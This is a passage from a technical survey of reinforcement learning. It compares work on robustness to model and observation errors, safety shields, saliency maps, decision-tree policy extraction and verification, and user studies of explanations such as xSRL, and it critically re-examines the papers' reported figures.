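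RHC-UCRL learns a model of the environment from experience and tracks how uncertain each prediction is. The agent chooses a policy using optimistic predictions, and the adversary chooses its reply using pessimistic ones. The agent maximises reward minus λ times any shortfall in safety, with no bonus for being safer than required. With this objective and λ = 30, the robot in the docking problem tries to dock about 40% of the time, close to the ideal 42%. The ordinary weighted sum, which includes the bonus, never comes close to 42%.

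The average violation per episode tends to zero as training continues, although the total may keep growing. The proven bound contains a constant raised to the power of the episode length. If the constant were 2 and an episode lasted 20 steps, that factor alone would be about a million, so the bound is of little use for predicting how soon a real agent would become safe.

Xu and colleagues designed TCRL for errors linked over time in the agent's observations, not in the environment itself. The attacker can change the disturbance only gradually from one step to the next, though larger disturbances can change by more. TCRL trains a network to estimate worst-case cost. For each possible next state, it calculates the range of actions the policy might take if its observation were slightly wrong, and assumes the costliest of them. Two further constraints limit how strongly successive rewards are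 correlated and how quickly their distribution changes, to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

Xu and colleagues prove that this calculation converges to the worst-case cost of a fixed policy. The proof doesn't establish that the network learns that value accurately, or that the trained policy stays within budget. Without any errors, TCRL earned between 7% and 17% less reward than the unprotected agent in each of the four tasks. The difference was largest in Ball-Circle, where the unprotected agent had a cost of 7.8, compared with 0 for TCRL.

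### What a wider set costs

In the docking problem, the robot gives up more reward as the range of models widens. The table below requires the robot to get 0.1 of cleaning even at the lowest docking success rate in the set. The last column gives its reward if docking succeeds half the time, as the simulator assumes.

| Lowest success rate in the set | How often the robot must try to dock | Work, if docking succeeds 50% of the time |
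|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 1.90 |
| 25% | 42% | 1.81 |
| 15% | 70% | 1.70 |
| 11% | 96% | 1.61 |
| 10% | No policy is good enough | – |

At 11% the robot can still meet the requirement by trying to dock almost constantly, but at 10% even constant attempts give only 0.095 of cleaning, so the guarantee is lost. The designer then has to relax the requirement, collect data that rule out the worst models, or buy a better dock.

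The shape of the uncertainty set affects how hard the computation is. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that a standard algorithm is efficient when the set limits either the sum of the changes to the probabilities or the largest single change, but gives hardness results for some other ways of measuring distance. *Fuz-RL* (2026) makes the calculation more tractable by dividing the set into nested levels, from small departures from the nominal model to large ones. A designer may therefore choose a shape because it is easy to compute with, even though the simulator's actual errors have a different shape.

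### Shields built from uncertain models

A shield's guarantee holds only for the model it uses to calculate risk. Suppose a shield blocks any action with a risk above 5%, and its model gives a 4% chance that someone will step out in front of the robot in a narrow passage. The shield lets the robot enter. If the true chance is 8%, the robot runs a larger risk than the designer meant to allow, and the shield's calculations don't show the error.

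The robust version replaces each probability with a range and takes the worst case:

risk(s, a) = the largest value, over all models P in the set, of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′),

where m(s′) is again the lowest risk achievable from the next state. With a rectangular set, this number is an upper limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state in every model in the set, over the steps that the shield looks ahead, provided that the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards.

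The ranges have to come from data. If people stepped out on 4 of 100 visits to the passage, a 95% confidence interval for the true chance runs from about 1% to 10%, so a shield with a 5% threshold would block the robot from entering. After 120 such events in 3,000 visits, the interval would be about 3.3% to 4.8%, and the shield would allow the robot in. Someone else has to make those visits, because the robot is blocked until the interval narrows. In a model with 1,000 such intervals, about 50 would miss the true value, so a guarantee for the whole building needs wider intervals than a guarantee for one passage.

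A shield with a threshold of zero is much less sensitive to errors in the probabilities, because it depends only on which transitions are possible. Changing a transition's probability from 4% to 8% does not affect it, but omitting a possible transition does. It is also the most likely to block every action, and if it then falls back on the least risky action, its guarantee no longer holds.

Ranges of probabilities don't help when the agent is unsure which state it is in. Ma and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Carr and others that guarantees safety when the agent only partly observes the state. A hospital with poor sensors and an uncertain model would need protection against both.

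### Whether one demand brings the other with it

The robust constrained problem requires both robustness and constraint satisfaction by definition, so a method that solves it shows only that the two are compatible. To show that one leads to the other, an experiment must train agents for only one and find that they also have the other. Some of these experiments include agents trained for only one property, and those agents mostly lack the other.

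Ma and colleagues trained two agents to cross a grid of 24 squares, some of which they had to avoid. The training grid was predictable, but in the test grid the agents sometimes slipped. CRPO enforces constraints only in the nominal model, so it learned the shortest path, which satisfies the constraint in training but risks violations when the agent slips. RRPO learned a longer path that stays clear of the forbidden squares.

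Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh tested an agent that trained against an adversary but had no constraint, and it exceeded the cost limit in both of two tasks. In the first, it had to balance a pole on a cart, and the cost was the cart's distance from the centre of the track. Its reward was nearly as high as that of RHC-UCRL, but after about 1,000 episodes its cost rose above the limit and stayed there. In the second, it had to hold a pendulum upright, and it earned more reward than RHC-UCRL but again broke the limit.

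Xu and colleagues took TCRL apart by removing either its worst-case cost estimate or its constraints on the reward sequence. These are average results under errors linked over time:

| Task | Full TCRL: cost | Full TCRL: reward | No cost estimate: cost | No cost estimate: reward | No reward constraints: cost | No reward constraints: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 3.8 | 709 | 17.5 | 699 | 0.0 | 588 |
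| Ball-Run | 1.6 | 1,155 | 27.6 | 1,169 | 2.7 | 1,066 |
| Car-Circle | 2.4 | 177 | 4.8 | 164 | 2.5 | 126 |
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 900 | 20.5 | 862 | 0.0 | 745 |

Without the cost estimate, the agents kept most of their reward, but their cost rose in every task. Cost stayed low when the reward constraints were removed instead, but reward fell. Each part of the method mainly secures the property it was designed for, as one would expect if a designer has to impose the two demands separately.

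The pole-balancing results are weak evidence of a link, because RHC-UCRL earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained agent. A cart near the centre has more room to recover from a push, so the limit on distance probably helped it keep the pole up. That benefit depends on what the constraint forbids, since a limit on how often the cart may change direction would probably have made the pole harder to balance under the same pushes.

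## Whether robust agents are easier to explain, and readable agents more robust

There is a more direct reason to expect a link between robustness and explainability than between either of them and constraint satisfaction. A gradient saliency map, one of the most common explanations, shows how fast an agent's output changes when each part of its observation changes. A robust agent should react less to irrelevant details, so its map should be clearer. Conversely, an engineer who can read a policy can see for which observations a small error would change the agent's action, and may be able to prove that no small error would change it for the others.

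### Why robustness might make a map clearer

Suppose the delivery robot estimates crowding with a camera. Its network measures the people in the corridor correctly, with a weight of 1, but it also responds slightly to 400 pixels of blank wall, with a weight of 0.01 each. The wall normally looks the same, so the robot still takes the short corridor when crowding is below 0.4. On a gradient saliency map, the people are bright and the wall is covered in faint specks. An attacker who can change every number by 0.05 can shift the crowding estimate by

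0.05 × (1 + 400 × 0.01) = 0.25.

The robot would then take the short corridor until true crowding reached 0.65, causing 0.21 bumps per delivery. If training removes the weights on the wall, the largest shift falls to 0.05 and the worst case falls to 0.101 bumps. The specks also disappear from the map.

One change has made the robot more robust and its map clearer, but 0.101 bumps is still over the budget of 0.08. The remaining errors affect how the robot sees the people. The problem doesn't show on the map because the robot should be looking at the people anyway.

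The idea comes from image classification. In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the input gradients of neural networks during training to make the networks more robust to attack and easier to interpret.

### Training a policy to have clear maps

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning with a method called DIGR. They wanted good explanations in real time. In the driving simulator CARLA, their agent received a camera image every 0.05 seconds, but a saliency map made by blurring each part of the image took 0.97 seconds. About 19 more images arrived while the computer drew one map. A gradient map took 0.002 seconds but was too noisy to interpret. DIGR trains a new policy whose fast maps resemble the slow ones:

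1. Train an ordinary policy, the teacher.
2. Collect observations from its episodes and make a blur map for each, scaled so that the brightest part scores 1.
3. Train a new network, the student, to choose actions as the teacher does, and penalise it for being sensitive to any part that scored 0.1 or less on the blur map.

The student minimises the average, over observations, of

(1/N) × (the sum of G_i over all parts i with P_i ≤ 0.1) + α × KL(teacher, student).

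P_i is the brightness of part i on the teacher's blur map, G_i is its brightness on the student's gradient map, and N is the number of parts. KL measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α is the weight on matching them.

Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on Breakout, on highway driving in CARLA, and on a MiniGrid task in which a red agent must fetch a green object. The students performed about as well as their teachers. For the MiniGrid task, Xing and colleagues also scored maps for 10,000 observations, assuming that the agent and its target matter and the empty floor doesn't. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random spot on the agent or target is brighter than a random spot on the floor.

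| Policy and type of map | Brightness on agent and target | Brightness on floor | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Ordinary, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Ordinary, blurring | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| DIGR, plain gradient | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

Xing and colleagues then attacked the MiniGrid and CARLA policies with four methods, including the fast gradient sign method. The DIGR policies were considerably more robust to all four. Students that imitated the teacher without the gradient penalty were slightly more robust than ordinary policies, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The paper shows these results only as curves, without numbers, which makes it hard to compare DIGR with other defences.

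This is good evidence that one training method can produce both properties. It doesn't show that robust agents have clearer maps, because Xing and colleagues trained for clear maps and then measured robustness. Their table also gives reason to doubt that clear maps indicate robustness. Guided backpropagation, a different way of calculating the gradient, gave an almost equally clear map of the ordinary policy, which was less robust.

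The policy may also be less robust than it appears. All four attacks rely on the policy's gradients, so they can fail when those gradients are very small, even if other perturbations would succeed. An attack that doesn't use gradients would have been a useful check.

DIGR also inherits the faults of the blur maps. When either of two nurses is enough to keep the robot out of a corridor, a blur map highlights neither, so DIGR would penalise the student for being sensitive to them. The imitation term counteracts this, but α limits how much.

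### What adversarial training does to sensitivity

To test the original argument, someone has to train for robustness and then look at what the agent is sensitive to. In the 2021 study of how attacks on adversarially trained Atari policies differ from attacks on ordinary ones, Korkmaz also mapped the sensitivity of both kinds. The method turns each pixel black in turn and records

K = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

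where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of future reward if it takes action a in state s, a is its usual choice, and a′ is its choice when the pixel is black. If the pixel doesn't change the action, K is zero.

Korkmaz measures how concentrated a map is by dividing the sum of its values by the square root of the sum of their squares. A map that is equally bright at n pixels and dark elsewhere scores √n, so squaring the score gives an effective number of bright pixels, out of 7,056 in total.

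| Game | Ordinary policy | Adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser, as the argument predicts, but not always more meaningful. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive to the part of the screen where the agent plays, while the adversarially trained policy's map was a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separated the policy's sensitivity from the features that matter in the game. In BankHeist, the two policies had similar patterns, and the ordinary policy's was around the fuel gauge. RoadRunner is less favourable to ordinary training, since the ordinary policy was sensitive to an area the agent can't visit.

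A map can also be sparse because it is nearly empty. If no single pixel could change a policy's action, K would be zero everywhere. The policy would be robust to single-pixel changes, but its map would not show why it acts as it does. The Pong map, with an effective four pixels, may be close to this case.

On a second measure, which uses action probabilities, both kinds of policy scored over 7,000 effective pixels in every game. This measure gives a positive score even to pixels with no effect, so it may hide real differences. The first measure seems more informative, but it does not test whether people understand the agent better.

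The argument also depends on robust training removing the sensitivities that ordinary training leaves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz calculated a small change to one frame that misled an ordinarily trained policy, then added it to every frame given to an adversarially trained policy in the same game. The adversarially trained policy lost 40% of the possible score in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and all of it in Pong. With random noise of the same size, it lost between 2% and 6%. Adversarial training had clearly left some of the old sensitivities in place, and Korkmaz's later tests with brightness and contrast suggest that it can also add new ones.

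Such a change can push an agent towards one particular action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the decisions it altered in an ordinary policy shifted to the same action. If an invisible pattern leads the policy to take that action, a faithful explanation has to include the pattern. A clean saliency map that leaves it out would be easier to read but less accurate. Even an accurate map only suggests an explanation, as Atrey and colleagues found when they moved objects around in Atari games.

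### Turning a network into a tree and checking it

The main argument for readable policies is that they are easier to verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. They wanted trees because it is easier to prove things about trees than about networks.

When it trains a tree, VIPER gives each state s a weight of

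V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward the network expects if it acts normally and the minimum is what it expects after the worst action. A state where any action will do gets a weight near zero, so the tree spends few questions on it. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for perfect play, while a version of the method without these weights needed 7,967. After training, a separate program tries to prove that the tree has some property, or finds a case where it doesn't.

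| Task | Numbers observed | Nodes in the tree | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | The action stays the same under small errors, at five states |
| Toy Pong | 5 | 31 | The paddle never misses the ball |
| Pole on a moving cart | 4 | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps |

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues picked five states at random and calculated the largest error in the observation that could not change the tree's action. It ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 in the observation's units, and each calculation took under three seconds. They tried the same on a neural network with Reluplex, a tool for proving properties of networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The tree was therefore much easier to verify. But the proofs cover only five states of the game, and Bastani and colleagues don't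 report whether the tree tolerated larger errors than the network did.

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same reasoning then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on indefinitely.

The first attempt at this proof failed, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Fifty clean games are only enough evidence for a failure rate below about 6%, so the tests could easily have missed this. The network didn't fail in this case, so the fault came from copying it into a tree. Bastani and colleagues examined the failure by hand, found the region where the tree chose badly, and added a question at the top of the tree to send the paddle a safer way. The proof then succeeded.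 Making the paddle slightly longer would also have fixed the fault.

This is the clearest case in which a policy's readability helped people correct it. But the proof that the tree always wins assumes exact knowledge of how the ball moves and a perfect reading of its position, so it holds only in nominal conditions and does not show that the tree is robust.

The pole result is narrower, because the proof uses simplified physics and starts with the pole almost upright. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the pole would settle upright, but neither the network nor the tree copied from it had that property. They had to train another tree from a conventional controller with a stability guarantee.

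All of these trees take positions and speeds as input, not pixels. In Atari Pong, something else has to turn the screen into seven numbers, and the proof covers errors in those numbers only up to a limit. If a tiny change to the image moved the estimated position of the ball by 3, the error would be too large for the proof to cover at any of the five states. Bastani and colleagues consider this a reasonable limitation, since most safety proofs need a model of the world in terms of positions and speeds anyway.

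The larger trees are also probably too big for a person to read. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions, and the tree that VIPER made for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, had 9,757 nodes. A computer can still check such a tree because its structure is simple. Size may also explain why Kohler and colleagues found that proofs took longer for networks that scored as harder to read.

### Fragile at a threshold but easy to verify

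A tree's action changes abruptly at each threshold. At a crowding level of 0.399, the delivery robot takes the short corridor, and an error of 0.001 is enough to send it the other way. Proofs that rely on smoothness don't apply at these jumps.

A different kind of proof works because a tree divides all possible observations into boxes, one for each leaf. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use this to find the smallest error that can change a tree's output:

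1. For each leaf, write down the range of every input that leads to it.
2. For each leaf with a different output, calculate how far each input would have to move to enter its range, and take the largest of these distances.
3. Take the smallest result over all these leaves.

In the robot's tree that distinguishes visiting hours, suppose a signal is 1 during visiting hours and 0 otherwise, and the tree splits it at 0.5. Outside visiting hours, with crowding at 0.3, the robot takes the short corridor. Two leaves would send it the long way:

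| Leaf | Change needed in crowding | Change needed in signal | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside visiting hours, crowding at least 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| During visiting hours, crowding at least 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No error below 0.1 can change the action. This bound is exact, unlike the loose certificates for neural networks, and the time needed to compute it grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

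The advantage disappears when a designer combines many trees, as people often do to improve accuracy. An attacker's change may move several trees to new leaves at once, so an exact check may have to consider combinations of leaves. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have about a trillion combinations. Chen and colleagues developed a faster method that gives a guaranteed lower limit on the smallest harmful error. For 200 trees that classify handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method. It verified 78% of the test images against errors of 0.2. Those trees had been trained to be robust, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers fooled ordinary combinations of trees.

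Gradient attacks can make trees look more robust than they are. A tree's output is constant except at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. A gradient saliency map of a tree would be blank for the same reason. A tester needs either the box method or an attack that tries different inputs without using gradients.

### Readable policies in changed environments

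A proof about small errors doesn't cover a new building or a new racetrack. Early comparisons suggested that readable programs handled such changes much better than networks. In 2018, Verma and colleagues trained both to drive in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their search method, NDPS, produced programs that switched between simple feedback controllers. These programs completed every new track, while the networks crashed on all of them.

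Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. The networks' reward had been

β × (speed along the track) − (speed across it) − (speed × distance from the centre),

with β = 1. For a car pointing straight along the track, this is speed × (β − distance from the centre). Setting β to 0.5 means that going faster stops paying off at half the distance from the centre, so a network has to drive more cautiously. The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column gives the share of the cautious networks that completed each new track, among those that had learned the training track.

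| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

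Caution seems to explain most of the difference, much as slower cars had more room for observation errors in Car-Run. But only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the 100% figures describe four networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a different explanation in Karel, a set of puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. Agents trained on small grids and then faced a grid of 100 by 100 squares. These are their average returns on the large grid:

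| Puzzle | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with sparse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The program could observe only simple facts, such as whether the square ahead was clear. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same kind of information, along with its own last action, the network did at least as well as the program on every puzzle. Such facts mean the same thing on a grid of any size, unlike a picture of the whole grid.

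Readability may still have helped indirectly. Nobody can read a rule about thousands of pixels, so a designer who wants a readable policy has to choose a few meaningful inputs, and those inputs can make the policy more robust. But a designer can give the same inputs to a network. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest testing programs on problems where they might have a real advantage, such as storing items in memory and retrieving them in a particular order.

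The evidence from Atari games has also become less favourable. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 games and claimed that neurosymbolic agents, which combine networks with readable rules, could adapt more easily because they learn separate skills that one can adjust or recombine. Adapting to a change is different from performing well before anyone has noticed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) expanded the collection to over 200 variations, including new colours and simpler rules, and found that deep and symbolic agents alike "largely fail" to generalise, although people usually find these changes trivial. A readable rule that depends on a regularity in the original game will fail when the regularity disappears, though a reader might see why.

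A tree's performance also depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained trees directly by trial and error, without a network to imitate, and compared them with VIPER's trees on 17 tasks, allowing at most 16 leaves. On a navigation task, VIPER and its teacher both scored 0, while the directly trained tree scored 49. On a task that involved crossing a slippery 8 by 8 grid, the teacher did well, and VIPER scored 0.85 while the directly trained tree scored 0.42.

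The 17 tests show that a small tree can match a network on an easy task. In pole balancing, the directly trained trees averaged 494 points and the better kind of network averaged 493. When the agent had to swing the pole up before balancing it, the two kinds of tree averaged 414 and 444, compared with 599 for the best network. None of the tests changed the environment after training, so they don't show whether the trees were robust.

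For that harder task, Vos and Verwer also found that a larger tree treated the two ends of the track almost as mirror images. It switched to one rule when the cart was left of −0.897 and to the mirrored rule when the cart was right of 0.912. If a tester reads a policy this way and finds that it handles one side of a symmetrical task very differently, that side is a good place to start looking for weaknesses.

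### Whether explanations stay the same

Explanations can be sensitive to small errors too. This is worrying when the explanation changes but the action doesn't. A nurse who hears different reasons on Monday and Tuesday for the same route, in almost the same conditions, can't rely on either. But if the delivery robot takes the long corridor at a reading of 0.41 and the short one at 0.39, its explanation should change because its action has.

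Robustness doesn't prevent this. Suppose the robot's chance of taking the short corridor is

0.9 − 0.5 × crowding + 0.001 × sin(5,000 × brightness).

The last term changes the chance by at most 0.002, so the robot is almost completely robust to changes in brightness. But a gradient map shows the slope, which swings between −5 and 5 for brightness and is always −0.5 for crowding. At some levels of brightness, the map would show brightness as ten times as important as crowding. Changing the brightness by about 0.0003 could then make it disappear from the map.

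A fragile policy can also have a map that never changes. The camera-based robot that responds to the blank wall gives every wall pixel the same weight in every image, so its map is always the same, but an attacker can still shift its estimate of crowding by 0.25.

Measurements on trained agents suggest that an explanation's stability depends heavily on the method used to produce it. In the Super Mario tests by Zuo and colleagues, stability varied widely between methods applied to the same agent, so the agent's robustness can't account for the difference. A stable map can also be uninformative. In CARLA, Xing and colleagues found that the ordinary policy's gradient maps kept highlighting the centre of the image, wherever the other cars were. Blur maps can be too slow for traffic. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres while the computer draws one, so even a perfectly stable map would be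 out of date by the time it was ready.

To test whether robust training makes explanations more stable, a researcher would have to apply the same explanation method to ordinary and robustly trained agents, disturb their observations slightly, and measure how much the explanations change when the action stays the same. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues made this comparison. The researcher would also have to check that the maps still respond when something important moves, since a map that is always blank would score perfectly for stability.

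## Whether explanations make constraints easier to keep

An explanation doesn't change what an agent does, so it can help keep a constraint only if a person or a program acts on it. Someone who reads the delivery robot's rule may notice that the robot blocks the fire exit, but the robot will keep blocking it until that person corrects the cost function. To find out whether explanations help, a researcher has to compare how well people or programs keep an agent within its limits with and without them. In most existing work, researchers instead build a system with both an explanation and a safety mechanism, so it is hard to tell what the explanation contributed.

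### Explaining what a shield blocks

A shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold. Designers usually store the result as a table of allowed actions for every state, which is almost as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this table into decision trees. They first sort all states into four risk categories:

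| Category | Meaning | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the risk threshold | Any action |
| Critical | Some actions are within the threshold and some are above it | Only the actions within it |
| Dangerous | Every action is above the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The agent has already broken the safety rule | Nothing |

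A person can then ask for an explanation at three levels. Suppose a car is at position 3 and there is an obstacle at position 7:

1. The first tree shows that the state is critical, because the distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. A second tree, which covers only states like this one, shows that the shield allows nothing but braking, because the distance is under 5 metres.
3. If the person asks why the car can't keep its speed, the method lists what could happen next. The car would reach position 5, and from there even braking would not prevent a collision.

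In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, the agent must cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. Each move has a 5% chance of sending it in a different direction, and the shield blocks any move with a risk above 0.075. In one state it blocks moving north, and the explanation lists sequences of events that end in a hole, with a combined probability of 0.08. The method stops listing sequences once their combined probability passes the threshold, so the risk of moving north is at least 0.08 and may be higher. A designer who took 0.08 as the exact risk might wrongly conclude that a threshold of 0.085 would permit the move.

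These trees explain the shield but don't make the policy any easier to understand. A reader can learn why the shield blocks the agent from going north, but not why the agent went east when the shield also allowed west.

### What the size of a tree shows

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by counting the nodes in each tree. These are the results for a simulated car on a motorway:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
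|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest task, the table has about 420 times as many entries as a single tree has nodes. Splitting that tree into two levels leaves about 100 nodes to read, a fifth as many. With a fixed speed, the two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree. The paper's appendix gives different sizes for the largest task, just under 70 and an average of 36, but their total is also about 100.

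Using two levels of trees instead of a single tree may not save much effort for someone who wants to understand a single decision. If the trees in the largest task were perfectly balanced, the reader would answer about nine questions in the single tree and about ten in total in the two smaller ones. The advantage of two levels is that the reader learns whether the situation is critical after the first five questions and can stop there.

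The number of nodes also depends on which questions the designer allows in the tree. Much of the first tree in the largest task deals with special cases, such as a car that can move into the right-hand lane and brake before it reaches the vehicle in front. Rieder and colleagues report that a question written for these cases would shrink the tree drastically. But the reader would then have to understand a more complicated question. A tree with only the question "does the shield allow this?" would have three nodes, but it would not explain why the shield allows or blocks an action.

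The trees also tend to be largest where the danger is greatest. On Frozen Lake grids where about 4% of squares were holes, they stayed small regardless of grid size. At 20%, they grew, because critical states are harder to separate from dangerous ones when several holes are close together.

Nobody has checked whether people understand these trees, and Rieder and colleagues mention a user study as future work. The study could show people traffic situations and ask which actions the shield would block, giving some the single tree and others the two levels.

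### One model for the guarantee and the explanation

The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, but how accurately they show which actions are safe on the road depends on the shield's traffic model. In the largest motorway task, Rieder and colleagues set the risk threshold to zero, so the shielded car should never have crashed. It crashed a few times during training because the model was slightly inaccurate. The trees come from the same model, so they would have listed the actions that led to those crashes as allowed.

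An explanation could help someone find such an error. Suppose the hospital's model gives a 4% chance that someone steps out of a doorway. A nurse who saw that figure and knew that it happens far more often could tell the engineer. The figure would belong in the third level of explanation, but Rieder and colleagues produce that level only for actions that the shield blocks. Wrongly allowing an action is more dangerous than wrongly blocking one, so an engineer would want the same list of possible consequences for allowed actions.

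Rieder and colleagues also trained agents with and without the shield, with five runs of each. On Frozen Lake, the shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while the others stayed near the start, where there were no holes. The trees did not cause this difference, since the shield would have blocked the same moves even if nobody had drawn them. The experiment shows that a designer can explain a constraint without weakening it.

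### Estimating the risk of a trained policy

A shield of this kind requires a model of the environment. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) explain agents without such a model. They hypothesise that safety in reinforcement learning is "intrinsically tied to explainability", because people who understand an agent can find and fix its faults.

Their method trains two networks to evaluate a finished policy. One estimates future reward and the other estimates future cost:

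Q_risk(s, a) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

The method then groups similar states and draws a graph. Each node is a group of states, labelled with a short description and the average of the two estimates. Each arrow is an action, labelled with the probability that it leads to the node it points to. If an agent has one policy for its task and another for safety, the arrows also show which policy usually chooses the action.

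Averaging can hide a hazardous state. If a node contains nine states with an expected cost of 0.01 and one with an expected cost of 0.5, the graph will show the average, 0.059. An engineer looking for large numbers could easily miss that node.

Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs on a simulated agent that steers towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. They explained the original agent, the same agent under attack, and agents protected by three existing safety methods: AdvExRL, RRL-MF and SQRL.

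| Agent | Actions that the graph predicts correctly | Error in estimated cost | Error in estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Protected by SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the error in estimated risk as less than 33.5%, but only the agent protected by AdvExRL has an error that low. The graphs are also least accurate about the actions of the protected agents, the ones somebody would deploy. Someone using a graph to predict a protected agent's next action would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

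For RRL-MF, the graph correctly showed which policy was in charge 94.7% of the time. But the task policy made most of the decisions, so a graph that always showed the task policy would also have scored well.

### What 270 people understood

Shefin and colleagues then recruited 270 people and divided them into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of the three protected agents with one of three explanations: estimates of reward and cost at particular moments, a graph without these estimates, or the xSRL graph, which combines them. Everyone also watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack once protected. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

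| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation, xSRL, works best. Each percentage is based on 270 answers, so for protected agents, participants gave 209 correct answers with xSRL and 199 with the plain graph. Even if all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. For unprotected agents there was no gap. There is stronger evidence that a graph works better than estimates alone, at least for unprotected agents.

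For the agent protected by RRL-MF, the paper reports 40.2% correct answers with the plain graph and 78.9% with xSRL, which makes xSRL look much better than this. The 40.2% is probably a misprint, because no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 40.2%, and the plain graph's average of 73.7% requires 67.8%, or 61 out of 90.

The study had no group that watched the videos without an explanation. This matters because participants were asked whether the agent succeeded, and the videos showed the answer. When Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, a video alone worked better than any other explanation they tried.

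People also did better on the protected agents, although the graphs predicted those agents' actions less accurately. This is probably because "it will avoid the obstacle and reach the goal" is a good guess about any agent with a working safety mechanism, even for someone who doesn't understand how the agent chooses its actions.

Participants were also asked to choose the safer of two agents under the same attack, only one of which had protection. This table shows how many of the 30 people in each group chose correctly:

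| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 12 (40%) | 28 (93%) | 23 (77%) |
| Graph only | 25 (83%) | 27 (90%) | 24 (80%) |
| xSRL | 21 (70%) | 27 (90%) | 25 (83%) |

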